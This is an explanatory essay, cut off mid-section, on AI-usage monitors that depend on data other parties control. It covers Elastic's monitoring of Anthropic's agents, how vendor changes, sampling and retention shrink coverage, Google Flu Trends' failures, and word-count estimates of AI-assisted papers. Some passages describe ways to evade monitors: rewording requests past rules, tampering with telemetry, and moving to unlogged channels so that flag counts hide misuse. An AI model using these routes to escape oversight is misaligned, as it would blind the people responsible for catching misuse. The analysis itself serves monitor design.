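# AI monitors that depend on data other parties control

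## What an AI monitor sees, and who shapes it

An AI monitor is a system that reads records of how people use AI, or of how an AI system behaves, and either flags individual cases or estimates how common such cases are. Employers run monitors to catch staff or software agents doing something unsafe, and AI companies run them to find customers who break the rules. A monitor usually reads logs and reports of the activity rather than observing it directly. Another party often writes these records and can change them without telling whoever runs the monitor.

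Elastic, a company that sells search and security software, runs a monitor of this kind over its own engineers' use of two AI agents from Anthropic. Claude Code works from the command line on a developer's machine. Cowork is part of Anthropic's desktop app and can read files, run code, search the web and act in services such as Slack and GitHub. *Monitoring Claude Code/Cowork at scale with OTel in Elastic* (Niemi, 2026) describes how Elastic's security team monitors both. The two programs emit five types of event: a user's prompt, a request to the model, an error, a tool's result, and the decision to allow or refuse a tool. Each event includes the user's email address and an identifier for the session (one conversation with the agent). The programs send these events through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for exporting logs and measurements, to a gateway that Elastic runs, which passes them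 to Elastic's database. There the team can look for unusual shell commands, unexpected access to internal systems, users who approve risky tools with little scrutiny, and sessions that cost too much.

Elastic owns the gateway, the database and the rules. Anthropic wrote the code that produces every event.

### View, cadence and score

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, give a definition precise enough to build on. They start from a trace $\tau$, the ordered list of messages in a session, and define a monitor $M$ by three components. The view $V_M(\tau) \subseteq \tau$ fixes which part of the trace the monitor reads. The cadence $C_M(\tau)$ fixes the messages at which it stops to judge. The scoring function $f_M$ assigns a suspicion score $\sigma_t$ at each of those points. Whoever runs the monitor picks a threshold $\theta$, and the first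 flag falls at

$$t^*(\theta) = \min\{t \in C_M(\tau) : \sigma_t \geq \theta\},$$

or never, if no score reaches the threshold. A rule of Elastic's that alerts on strange shell commands fits this easily: the view is the tool events, the cadence is every such event, and the score is simply match or no match.

The fit is looser than it looks, though. Pramod and colleagues hold the complete trace of every session in their benchmark, so they can choose how much of it to show the monitor. Elastic never holds the complete trace. It receives only what remains after Anthropic's software, the engineer's laptop and the network have each affected the data. From here on, "view" means the part of what happened that reaches the monitor, regardless of who determines it.

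Some monitors flag single sessions and others estimate totals. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025) find a similar divide between methods that examine individual samples and methods that examine batches in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, a survey of how engineers monitor machine-learning systems. Vendors also sell the two kinds of data separately. Anthropic's *Compliance API*, for example, lists per-event records for security and legal teams, and aggregated usage and cost figures for finance and IT. The difference matters most when something goes wrong, because an analyst can open a flagged session to see whether the flag was right, but can check a total only by measuring the same thing another way. This was true of the totals from Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu from people's searches. In practice, teams often use one set of alerts for both purposes, investigating them one at a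 time and then reading the monthly count as a trend.

### From an event to a flag

Suppose an engineer asks Cowork to clean up a folder, and the agent runs a shell command to do it. The engineer and the agent determine what happens. Everything after that is record-keeping, and control of the record passes from one party to another several times.

The instrument is the code that turns an event into a record. By default it runs on the engineer's own computer, but Anthropic supplies it and so decides which events are recorded and what each record contains. In April 2026, Niemi wrote that Cowork's events included prompt text and tool details by default. Anthropic's *Configuration changelog* (2026) lists a new setting for capturing content, dated 25 June. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, events now contain only metadata, such as tool names, timings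 and costs, unless the customer turns on content capture. Some older versions of the app keep sending content until they are updated.

A company that had copied Elastic's April setup and had not changed it since would therefore have lost the text of prompts and shell commands one laptop at a time. Its cost alerts would still work, but its search for strange shell commands would run without finding any, because the withheld text arrives as a placeholder word, according to Runlayer, a firm whose product receives the same logs.

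During transport, the record travels over the laptop's network connection to the company's collector, the server that receives it. The company's network team controls most of this step, but the vendor decides what the app does when delivery fails. Anthropic warns that, for customers who reach Claude through another firm's cloud, the app drops records without showing an error if the collector is unreachable.

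Both sides shape the field format (the names, types and meanings of the values in a record). Niemi's team had to convert Anthropic's numeric fields because Elastic's database would otherwise have stored them as text, which it could not add up. Niemi also describes putting a session's events back in order using a counter that rises with each event. Anthropic now documents that this counter restarts when a paused session resumes, and tells customers to sort by time first. An analyst who relies on the counter alone can therefore get the events in the wrong order, whether the software changed or only its documentation. Sometimes the vendor does announce a format change. In June, Anthropic (2026) renamed an identifier that the app sends to connected servers and told customers to update any log filters that matched the old value.

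Sampling, in the broad sense, is any decision to keep only part of the data. Anthropic's *Monitoring*, as it stood in June 2026, gave a limit of 512 characters for any single string in a tool's input and about 4,000 for the whole input, so the end of a long command never reached the customer's rules. The customer samples too. A collector that keeps only error records discards every successful tool call, including any harmful command that worked.

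How long data is kept limits how far back a monitor can check. Elastic stores its own telemetry and can keep it as long as it likes, while a customer who relies on a vendor's storage is bound by the vendor's terms. OpenAI keeps its compliance logs for business customers of ChatGPT for 30 days. Microsoft keeps its logs of staff using other firms' AI apps for 180 days, and creates them only for customers who have turned on pay-as-you-go billing. The monitor then processes the record, which is the only step the company fully controls.

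Customers can also view many of the same sessions through Anthropic's Compliance API, which lets them download transcripts that Anthropic records on its own servers as requests reach the model. Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* gives a default retention period of six years, far longer than either of the other vendors' terms. The transcripts contain what the user asked and what Claude returned, but not activity on the device that didn't pass through the model. They also lack the cost figures and workspace paths that the telemetry has, and they exclude Claude Code sessions that run through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud.

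The vendor can expand what the monitor sees as well as restrict it. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced the release that added Cowork and Claude Code sessions to the Compliance API. A customer who then included those sessions in an existing count of flags would have seen the count rise even if staff had not changed what they were doing.

### What a count of flags measures

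Judging a monitor requires knowing whether each session was actually misuse (the ground truth). Recall ($h$) is the share of recorded misuse sessions that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate ($f$) is the share of recorded harmless sessions that it flags. Neither rate accounts for sessions with no record, so a third measure is needed. Coverage ($c$) is the share of relevant activity that leaves a usable record the monitor can see. Whether a record is usable depends on the rule the monitor applies. A record stripped to metadata is sufficient for a cost alert but useless for a search of shell commands, so the same logs can provide high coverage for one rule and none for another.

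Pramod and colleagues report recall with the false positive rate held below 0.1, because they reason that a company can handle only so many false alarms. They avoid the F1 score, a common summary of accuracy, because it shifts with the proportion of harmful cases, and misuse is far rarer in practice than in a benchmark. Because misuse is so rare, a limit of 0.1 is also much too high for a large company, since it would allow about 90,000 false flags on 900,000 recorded sessions.

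If $N$ is the number of sessions and $p$ the misuse rate, the number of flags to expect is

$$\text{expected flags} = N \cdot p \cdot c \cdot h + N \cdot (1-p) \cdot c \cdot f.$$

The first term counts true flags, and the second counts false flags. As an invented and optimistic example, suppose there are a million sessions, of which one in 10,000 is misuse ($p = 0.0001$), and the monitor has a recall of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.001. Suppose coverage then falls from 0.9 to 0.6.

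| | Coverage 0.9 | Coverage 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse sessions that took place | 100 | 100 |
| True flags | 72 | 48 |
| False flags | 900 | 600 |
| All flags | 972 | 648 |
| Share of flags that are true | 7.4% | 7.4% |

Total flags and confirmed cases both fall by a third, although misuse has not changed. Confirmed cases are the figure a security team is most likely to report to management. Reviewers would notice nothing odd in the alerts themselves, since about one in fourteen still turns out to be real.

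Misuse has little effect on the total number of flags. If every misuser stopped tomorrow, flags at the original coverage would drop from 972 to 900, or 7 percent, so with these numbers better behaviour alone could not produce a fall of a third. If misuse doubled while coverage fell to 0.6, the total would still fall, to 696.

Dividing the flags by the number of recorded sessions gives 1.08 flags per thousand in both columns, which removes the false trend. But this correction works only if records go missing evenly. Suppose coverage of harmless sessions stays at 0.9 while coverage of misuse sessions drops to 0.3, because the people responsible have moved somewhere that isn't logged. True flags then fall by two-thirds, from 72 to 24, but total flags fall by only about 5 percent, from 972 to 924, and the rate per recorded session falls by about as much. If flags arrive independently, a count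 of that size has a standard deviation of about 31, so an analyst could easily mistake the drop of 48 for chance variation.

The example gives every quantity, but a real company would know some of them much better than others. It can estimate the false positive rate by reviewing the flags it already has. Recall is harder to estimate because it depends on the misuse that the monitor missed. At coverage of 0.9, the monitor misses 18 sessions among some 899,000 unflagged ones, and a random sample of 50,000 unflagged sessions would contain one of them on average. Leest and colleagues note that in many deployed systems the true labels arrive late or only in part, so engineers have to work from proxies.

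Coverage is a worse problem still, because the records don't show how many others are missing. Finding out requires a source outside the data path. Elastic has such a source for part of what it monitors. Niemi describes matching Claude's telemetry against logs from the company's endpoint security software, which separately records the processes that run on each machine. Niemi does this to investigate incidents, but it would also reveal a gap in the telemetry if a command appeared in the endpoint log with no matching event from Claude.

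Three kinds of party can change these quantities while the monitor's own rules stay the same. A provider-side change comes from whoever runs the platform or the logging service, for its own reasons, as when Anthropic altered what Cowork's events carry by default. A subject-side change comes from the people or AI systems under observation, whether or not they mean to affect the monitor. For example, Cowork sessions that start in a web browser send only metadata, so the shell-command search no longer covers an engineer who switches to the browser for convenience. A contributor's change happens when someone publishes a count compiled from other organisations' reports, and one of those organisations starts to report more, or less, or by a different definition.

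## When the platform changes its own service: Google Flu Trends

The best-known suspected case of a platform disrupting a monitor by changing its own service is Google Flu Trends, which did not involve AI agents. Google launched this free service in November 2008 to estimate flu levels from people's searches, first in the United States and later in 28 other countries. It missed the start of a pandemic in 2009, and its estimates were far too high in the winter of 2012–13. Google closed it in 2015. Google ran both the search engine and the flu model, but it is still unsettled whether its changes to the search engine caused the later errors.

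### How Google turned searches into a flu estimate

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the official American flu figures. Doctors' practices and clinics send it weekly reports, which it uses to calculate the share of visits that are for influenza-like illness (a fever with a cough or sore throat). The figures come out one to two weeks late. Google wanted a nowcast, an estimate of the current share before the CDC published it. The CDC's figures were also the reference series, the slower but trusted measurement against which anyone could check the nowcast.

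Google's engineers started from the 50 million most common searches made in the United States between 2003 and 2008. For each one they worked out a query fraction, the number of times people in a region typed it in a given week divided by all searches there that week. They then tested each of the 50 million on its own in the CDC's nine regions, to see how closely it had followed the official figures, and ranked them. Finally they added up the fractions of the top-ranked searches, tried lists of different lengths, and kept the 45 that together gave the best fit. The model was a single equation,

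$$\text{logit}(I(t)) = \alpha\,\text{logit}(Q(t)) + \varepsilon,$$

where $I(t)$ is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness in week $t$, $Q(t)$ is the combined fraction of the 45 searches, and $\varepsilon$ is the error. The logit, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, keeps the estimate between 0 and 100 percent. The engineers fitted one value of $\alpha$ for the whole country to 1,152 data points, which were 128 weeks in each of nine regions. They had set aside 42 later weeks per region for a final test, and there the estimates had a mean correlation of 0.97 with the official figures.

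The equation works only while a given amount of illness corresponds to the same share of searches. Dividing flu searches by all searches removes the effect of Google's growth, but it does not correct for anything that makes flu searches a larger share of the total.

Google's engineers never meant the service to replace official surveillance, as Stefansen (2014) repeated on Google's behalf in *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine*. People relied on it anyway. According to Santillana (2014), the head of the CDC's flu surveillance and outbreak team said she monitored it "all the time", and some researchers had begun using it as the ground truth for their own studies.

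### Too low in 2009, too high from 2011

The H1N1 "swine flu" virus reached the United States in the spring of 2009, outside the normal flu season. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013) found in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* that Google's model picked up 3 percent of the national rise in visits for flu-like illness above the seasonal baseline that spring. In New York City, where the outbreak was severe, it picked up 2 percent of the rise.

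The model's estimates for that first wave moved at roughly the right times but by a small fraction of the right amount, a failure that correlation hid. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a joint study by Google and the CDC, reported a correlation of only 0.29 for the wave, leaving out two weeks of extreme media attention. Olson and colleagues kept those weeks in and found that the same model explained 91 percent of the week-to-week variation in the national figures. They concluded that correlation is not an adequate test of such a system. Anyone who validates a count of AI misuse by checking that it rises and falls with another series faces the same problem.

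On 24 September 2009 Google replaced the model with one also trained on data from the first months of the pandemic. The new model used about 160 search terms, up from about 40. It tracked the autumn wave well, estimating a peak of 7.1 percent of visits, compared with the official figure of 7.7 percent.

Google Flu Trends' estimate was then above the official figure in 100 of the 108 weeks between 21 August 2011 and 1 September 2013. The errors drew little public notice until the winter of 2012-13. Winstein (2013), in *Google Flu Trends appears to be overstating 2012-13 U.S. flu intensity*, charted the public data up to 26 January and found a gap of 6.3 percentage points in the latest week. In February the journal Nature ran *When Google got flu wrong*, which called the error a temporary setback for a promising method.

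Google's explanation came later that year from Copeland, Romano and colleagues, in *Google Disease Trends*. For the worst week they gave 10.56 percent against an official 4.52, a gap of 6.04 points. This is the week Winstein had charted, and the gap had probably shrunk because late reports had since raised the official figure. They also reran the same type of model after training it on data up to 2012:

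| Week starting | Official figure | Flu Trends as published | Same model, retrained on 2003–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 December 2012 | 6.07% | 7.90% | 6.17% |
| 30 December 2012 | 4.65% | 8.62% | 6.38% |
| 6 January 2013 | 4.33% | 10.11% | 7.62% |
| 13 January 2013 | 4.52% | 10.56% | 8.21% |
| 20 January 2013 | 4.22% | 9.41% | 7.44% |

In three of these weeks, Flu Trends gave more than double the true figure, which matches the usual summary of its error. The error was smaller when the peaks are compared, as Flu Trends peaked at 10.6 percent, about three-quarters above the official peak of 6.1 percent. Over the whole season the error was larger, and Olson and colleagues found that the model's excess above the seasonal baseline was 2.68 times the official excess.

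### Overfitting and provider-side change

When a provider changes its service, a monitor's records can change even though the thing being measured stays the same. Here, the same number of sick and worried people would produce a different $Q(t)$ because Google had redesigned the search page. David Lazer and three other researchers, who made the main argument that this had happened, called such changes "blue team" dynamics, to distinguish them from "red team" dynamics, in which people manipulate the data on purpose.

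Anthropic's change to Cowork's events removed part of the record. The changes that Lazer's group suspected at Google would instead have altered what people typed. Google's logs would still have recorded the typing accurately, so an audit for missing or damaged records would have found nothing wrong.

Overfitting, by contrast, can make a model fail even if the provider changes nothing, because the model has learned accidents of its training data and relies on a relationship that never held in general. Flu Trends was at high risk of this. With 50 million candidate searches and 1,152 data points, many searches were bound to match the flu figures by luck or because both follow the seasons. Searches about high school basketball, a winter sport, made the top 100, though not the final 45.

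The two faults need different remedies. More varied training data helps reduce overfitting, but training a model to account for a provider's change requires data collected after that change. Testing on held-out data can expose overfitting if those data differ enough from the training data, but it can't reveal a change the provider hasn't made yet.

Overfitting accounts for most of the 2009 failure. Cook and colleagues broke down the original model's search volume by topic. Complications of flu and their symptoms, including the misspelling "pnumonia", made up 48 percent. Antibiotics and related diseases such as strep throat made up another 28 percent, and symptoms of flu itself only 8 percent. Most of these searches tracked flu well in an ordinary winter but poorly in May. Lazer told Live Science, in *Data Fail! How Google Flu Trends Fell Way Short*, that the model was "part flu detector,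 and part winter detector". Cook and colleagues had thought the model wasn't overfitted because it did well on a held-out season, but that season, like those in the training data, contained only seasonal flu.

They also suggested that people may use different search words when they fall ill in summer. They noted that ill people went to the doctor more readily in the first weeks of the pandemic, which would have raised the official figure itself. None of these explanations depends on a change to Google's search engine.

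The errors from 2011 onward are harder to explain by overfitting alone. The rebuilt model was trained on data from a pandemic as well as ordinary winters, and flu symptoms now made up 69 percent of its search volume. It followed the official figures closely for two live seasons before the long run of overestimates began, so something seems to have changed in 2011 or soon after.

### The case against Google's search engine

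Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, followed up an argument that the same group had made in the journal Science that March. Taken together, the argument has five steps:

1. Flu Trends assumed a fixed relationship between illness and the relative volume of certain searches.
2. Google kept altering its search engine, and reported 86 changes in June and July 2012 alone.
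3. Two earlier changes could have increased flu searches in particular. In June 2011 Google reported that it was suggesting additional searches, so that someone who looked up flu might see a link to flu treatments. In February 2012 it reported that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever or cough, which could lead them to look up how to tell flu from a cold.
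4. Searches for flu treatments, and for the difference between flu and a cold, rose and fell with Flu Trends' errors.
5. Media panic, the usual explanation, fits the dates badly. The errors started more than a year before the panic of 2012–13, and the model had coped with earlier scares.

*The Parable of Google Flu* concluded that changes to the search engine were a more likely cause of Flu Trends' errors than media coverage, though the coverage may have contributed. Ryan Kennedy, who co-wrote the paper, told Communications of the ACM in *What Happens When Big Data Blunders?* that Google's new features would affect Flu Trends "in ways we cannot currently anticipate".

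The evidence is circumstantial. The 86 changes counted gave Google many opportunities to disturb the data, but most of them may have had nothing to do with flu. Suggested searches arrived two months before the run of overestimates began, which fits the argument well. But the diagnosis feature came too late to explain the first winter's errors, because the estimate was already about 65 percent too high in the first week of 2012.

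Cook and colleagues' breakdown also makes a large effect through treatment searches alone look unlikely. Cold and flu remedies made up only 4 percent of the rebuilt model's search volume in 2009, and a category of that size would have to grow 26-fold to double the total by itself. This doesn't refute the argument, because Google might have filed a search such as "flu treatment" under another heading.

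The fourth step is the weakest, because it fits the rival explanation equally well. People frightened by news of a bad flu season will look up treatments and how to tell flu from a cold, whether or not Google suggests those searches. Also, because Google never published the terms in its model, Lazer's group had to find these searches indirectly, using a public Google tool that matches searches to a given data series.

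### The case for media panic

Copeland and colleagues blamed heavy news coverage. They already knew that publicity could distort the model, because traffic on one of its search terms went up immediately when the New York Times printed the term in 2008. They had built "spike detectors" to remove such surges, but designed them for bursts of three to seven days, the usual length of a news-driven surge. In 2012–13 the extra searching lasted all season. Research on another platform makes the mechanism plausible. *National and Local Influenza Surveillance through Twitter* (Broniatowski, Paul and Dredze, 2013) reports that media attention increases the number of messages that mention flu without referring to an actual infection.

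The weekly figures from that winter also support this explanation. Flu Trends was 30 percent too high in the week of 23 December and 133 percent too high two weeks later, as official flu activity fell and the estimate climbed. A feature that Google had introduced in 2011 or early 2012 would not on its own produce a jump like that within two weeks. Part of the jump may come from the holidays, when people put off routine appointments and flu accounts for a larger share of visits. Retraining the model on data up to 2012 removed about two-fifths of the error in the worst week. The remaining error would be expected if something new happened that winter, but the training data also included at most one winter with Google's new features and eight without them, so the older data may have outweighed the recent data.

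Lazer and colleagues objected that Google's chart of news coverage against error appeared to have no news data before 2010, so it left out the bird flu scare of 2005–06 and most of the swine flu pandemic. They also objected that Google measured error in percentage points, which makes a bad estimate in a mild winter look small. In points, the error in the first week of 2012 was only a fifth as large as the error a year later, but it was still an overestimate of 65 percent, in a winter without a comparable panic.

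Their point about earlier scares is less persuasive than it looks. Google had fitted the rebuilt model to data from both the bird flu scare and the spring of 2009, so a good match in those periods was to be expected. Only the autumn of 2009 was a live test, which the model passed, though its estimates were if anything too low.

When Google repaired Flu Trends in 2013, it reduced the influence of searches that rose with news coverage and also adopted a different statistical method. Because it made both changes at once, the repair could not serve as an experiment. The new estimates were lower, but they still exceeded the official figure in 23 of the next 31 weeks, and the peak was about 30 percent too high. Lazer and colleagues could not tell whether the changes had improved how the model used searches or had only lowered its estimates.

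The two winters probably had different main causes. Panic explains the surge of January 2013 better than any feature of the search page, but it explains 2011–12 poorly. For that winter, a change Google made to its service is a good but unproven candidate. The causes could also have combined, if a frightened reader typed "flu" and Google then suggested three more flu searches. Google could have checked this by separating typed searches from clicks on suggestions. Copeland and colleagues do not discuss changes to the search page.

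### The 2014 exchange and a later defence

Broniatowski, Paul and Dredze (2014) replied to the Science article that July with *Twitter*, a letter about the opportunities that Twitter offered. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in their *Response*, agreed that Flu Trends' problems were not inherent in all work with big data, and that the public availability of Twitter's data was a real advantage. They added that both Twitter and its users could manipulate the data, and described the algorithm that picks trending topics as "subject to constant and invisible tinkering". Researchers can therefore download the data without knowing how the platform produced them.

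Five years later, Kandula and Shaman (2019) defended Flu Trends more fully in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, arguing that critics had judged it against figures that nobody had at the time. The CDC publishes a provisional figure for each week and revises it as late reports come in, so they measured both Flu Trends and the provisional figure against the final one. Outside the 2012–13 season, Flu Trends' mean squared error was about 2.5 times that of the CDC's provisional figure, a respectable result for a service that arrived a week earlier. In 2012–13, its error was 33 times that of the provisional figure.

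They then showed that a standard statistical model could have corrected much of this by using both series from the preceding weeks. The correction cut the error by 44 percent overall and, according to their table of results, by 89 percent in 2012–13 (their abstract gives 80). It works because the errors were regular, whatever their cause, so it does not settle the dispute between Google and Lazer's group. It also requires a new official figure every week. The CDC supplies one for flu, but a company that counts AI misuse usually has no equivalent.

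In October 2014, Stefansen announced that Google's new US model would take in CDC data as the season went on. Stefansen also wrote that Google had retrained the original model once a year, but Copeland and colleagues had said that Google made no annual updates after 2009. Kandula and Shaman list revisions in 2009, 2013 and 2014, which supports Copeland and colleagues' account. Google's description of its maintenance could therefore have misled an outsider trying to date a change in the estimates.

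The new model ran for one season. On 20 August 2015, Google's *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* announced that the company would stop publishing estimates and instead supply search data to the CDC, Columbia University and a group at Boston Children's Hospital and Harvard. The only reason it gave for the closure was a wish to let specialists build their own models. Google told MobiHealthNews that it had not lost confidence in the accuracy of the data (*Google Flu Trends website shuts down*).

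### The search data kept changing

After Google closed Flu Trends, it still provided search data through other services, and that data kept changing. Google Trends, a public website, shows the relative popularity of a search on a scale from 0 to 100. Google Health Trends gives approved researchers figures they can compare between places and periods. Both services use a sample of searches, and Google decides how to draw it.

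The sample behind Google Trends data varies even when Google doesn't change its method. Medeiros and Pires (2021), in *The Proper Use of Google Trends in Forecasting Models*, downloaded the same ten-year series for "GDP Growth" in Brazil on different days and found a correlation of only 0.5 between two of the copies. Averages of seven downloads had a correlation of 0.92. Averaging helps because the differences are random, but it would not correct for a lasting change in how Google draws the sample.

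In 2022, Google told users of Health Trends by email that it would draw on "a more comprehensive sample of search requests". The change took effect on 18 July, but it altered all the figures back to 1 January. Myburgh (2022), in *Infodemiologists Beware*, could measure the effect only because the old figures had been downloaded in June for an unrelated project. Across 421 topics in 30 countries, the median correlation between the June and July downloads was about 0.96 for each of the years 2019, 2020 and 2021, but 0.26 for the first months of 2022.

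The earlier years act as a control, since both downloads contain the ordinary sampling noise. Part of the drop may come from comparing 21 weeks rather than a full year, but the figures also shifted in a consistent direction. About three-quarters of the unusually large differences in 2022 were increases. A researcher who first downloaded the data that August would have seen interest in many topics appear to rise at New Year. Months after the change, Google still hadn't mentioned it in its documentation.

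This is much firmer evidence of a change by the provider than anyone has for Flu Trends. Google announced the change and gave its date, and Myburgh had figures for the same weeks from before and after. For Flu Trends, Lazer's group had only the dates of some new features.

Djorno, Santillana and Yang (2025), in *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing*, note that the Google Trends website lists improvements to its data collection or its assignment of searches to places in 2011, 2016 and 2022. Flu Trends also began to overestimate flu in 2011, which may be a coincidence. In their own collection of flu-related searches, the number of zeros rose by 40 percent at the start of 2024. Google reports a zero when a search falls below an undisclosed privacy threshold, so the increase could reflect less interest or a higher threshold. They suspect another update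 but have no confirmation. Using the raw data made their forecasts of flu hospitalisations worse than using no search data. After they grouped similar searches, smoothed the series and removed long-term trends, the same data improved the national forecast by 58 percent.

AI answers could disturb these figures again. Someone who reads a full answer at the top of the results page has less reason to search a second time, and someone who asks a chatbot about a fever may not search at all. Google Trends reports shares of all searches, so the flu figures would fall only if health questions moved to AI faster than other questions. Such a drop would look much like a mild flu season.

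## When the people being measured change their behaviour

When people take their health questions to a chatbot instead of Google, Google's flu data changes because of the subjects, not the provider. Subjects can change the data by deliberately manipulating it, by adapting their behaviour without intending to affect it, or by moving to a channel that the monitor doesn't cover.

A misuser might manipulate a monitor by rewording requests so that a rule no longer matches them, which lowers recall. Outsiders can also feed a monitor false records. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists tampering with telemetry among the threats to software built on AI models.

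People can also alter the data without meaning to. Google's voice assistant offered Cleopatra as an example of something to ask about, which inflated views of Wikipedia's article on her so much that Pew Research Center (2026) left the article out of an analysis of page views.

People can also move to another channel, whether or not they are trying to avoid the monitor. For example, anyone can download the files of an open-weight model and run it on a private computer, which leaves no log with the company that made it. The monitor's coverage then falls.

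Three better-known ideas describe narrower cases. Goodhart's law holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it to control something. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes people who know something about a classifier and change their attributes to get a better result, even though this takes effort or money, while the classifier's designer tries to judge them by their original attributes. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) explains performative prediction, which Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020, as the case in which a model's predictions influence the outcomes they are meant to forecast. In all three, the measurement or its use causes the change, but a subject-side change can have other causes. For example, the people who looked up Cleopatra were not reacting to Wikipedia's page counts.

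### Estimating AI writing from word counts

Attempts to measure how much scientific writing involves AI are an unusually well-documented example. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, many researchers have used large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, to write or edit their papers, often without saying so. Software that judges one text at a time has trouble detecting these papers. In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) ran a leading detector on paper abstracts before and after an LLM had revised them, and the scores hardly changed. Other researchers therefore count words across many thousands of papers.

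Epidemiologists had estimated deaths from Covid by comparing the deaths in a year with the number expected without the pandemic. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) adapted this method to compare the share of abstracts containing a given word with the share expected from the word's trend before ChatGPT. In their preprint, *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, "delves" appeared in 28 times as many 2024 abstracts as expected, and the much more common word "potential" appeared in an extra 4.5 percent of all abstracts. By combining many such words, they concluded that at least 13.5 percent of biomedical abstracts from 2024 had gone through an LLM.

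Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, derived a tighter bound. Let $\beta$ be the share of papers written with some help from an LLM. Let $p_{\text{human}}$ be the share of papers containing a certain word among those written without an LLM, and $p_{\text{LLM}}$ the share among those written with one. The share of all papers that contain the word is then

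$$q = (1-\beta)\,p_{\text{human}} + \beta\,p_{\text{LLM}}.$$

This is the earlier equation for expected flags, divided by the number of recorded sessions. A paper that contains the word is a flag, $p_{\text{LLM}}$ is the recall, $p_{\text{human}}$ is the false positive rate and $\beta$ is the rate of the thing being counted. Subtracting $p_{\text{human}}$ from both sides gives the excess,

$$q - p_{\text{human}} = \beta\,(p_{\text{LLM}} - p_{\text{human}}),$$

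and solving for $\beta$ gives

$$\beta = \frac{q - p_{\text{human}}}{p_{\text{LLM}} - p_{\text{human}}} \;\geq\; \frac{q - p_{\text{human}}}{1 - p_{\text{human}}}.$$

Nobody can observe $p_{\text{LLM}}$ directly because nobody knows which papers had an LLM's help. But it can't be more than 1, and setting it to 1 gives the largest possible denominator and therefore the smallest possible answer.

In an example from Holzwarth and colleagues, the word "these" appeared in 50 percent of the December 2025 abstracts in their collection of open-access biomedical papers. The trend from 2018 to 2022 predicted 33 percent. Dividing the excess of 17 percentage points by the 67 percent of abstracts expected not to contain the word gives 25 percent, so at least a quarter of the abstracts had an LLM's help.

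A single word gives a weak bound because plenty of AI-edited abstracts don't contain it. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore started from a list of 379 marker words and counted papers that contained at least one word from a chosen set. If nearly every AI-edited paper contains a word from the set, $p_{\text{LLM}}$ is close to 1 and the bound is close to the true share. They tried sets of different sizes, dropped those with too much statistical error, and took the highest remaining bound as their estimate:

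| Share with signs of LLM help | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Full papers | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% |

The 89 percent figure, published in August 2026, is higher than most earlier estimates, partly because AI use has grown and partly because the method has changed. By the new method, the share roughly doubled, from 31 percent in 2024 to 68 percent in December 2025. Comparing that 68 percent with Kobak and colleagues' 13.5 percent for abstracts in 2024 would instead suggest a fivefold rise.

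### What happened after researchers named the words

In March and April 2024, several papers listed words that ChatGPT seemed to overuse, and the lists spread quickly among researchers. Geng and Trotta tracked these words in 1.3 million abstracts on arXiv, a website where scientists post papers, often before a journal has accepted them. Use of words such as "delve" and "intricate" began to fall in April 2024, almost as soon as the lists appeared. "Significant" and "additionally", which a less widely cited paper had named, kept becoming more common.

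Geng and Trotta concluded that writers were still using LLMs but avoiding words that might reveal this. Avoiding these words takes little effort. When the researchers told an LLM to avoid four of the best-known ones while revising abstracts, it used them less, though it didn't drop them completely.

Another group had suggested that GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, was the cause. Geng and Trotta replied that a new model would have produced a later drop. The timing is good evidence that the launch didn't cause the first decline, but it can't rule out the adjustments that vendors also make to models between launches.

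Writers' caution explains the later figures less well. For *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues counted words in every paper from CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers. "Delve" rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026. In the same years, "underscore" rose from 0.12 to 0.83 and then to 1.23. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) reports a similar rise at MDPI, a large journal publisher, where the share of articles containing "underscore" or a variant grew from 0.8 percent in 2021 to 22.8 percent in 2025.

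If publicity alone had driven the changes, "underscore" should have fallen too, because it was also widely known as a sign of AI. Newer models may have stopped overusing one word but not the other, or writers may find "underscore" less embarrassing. Either way, a list of markers goes out of date quickly. Of the 17 that Kosch and colleagues tested, 11 had more than doubled from their 2021–22 level by 2024, but only six were still at double that level in 2026.

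Word counts alone can't separate the two causes, as an invented example makes clear. Suppose 30 percent of papers have an LLM's help, and a certain word appears in 1 percent of the other papers and 10 percent of the AI-assisted ones. Then

$$q = 0.7 \times 0.01 + 0.3 \times 0.10 = 0.037,$$

and the excess over the human rate is 0.027. Now the vendor releases a model that uses the word less, so that it appears in only 3 percent of AI-assisted papers. The overall share falls to 0.016 and the excess to 0.006, a drop of 78 percent, although exactly as many people use AI as before. An analyst who assumed that $p_{\text{LLM}}$ was still 0.10 would conclude that AI use had fallen from 30 percent of papers to under 7 percent.

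The figures would be the same if the vendor changed nothing and writers removed the word from seven in ten of the AI-assisted papers that contained it. Both the vendor's update (a provider-side change) and the writers' edits (a subject-side change) change $p_{\text{LLM}}$, so telling them apart requires other evidence, such as the date of the update or samples of the new model's writing.

### Avoiding the words and copying them

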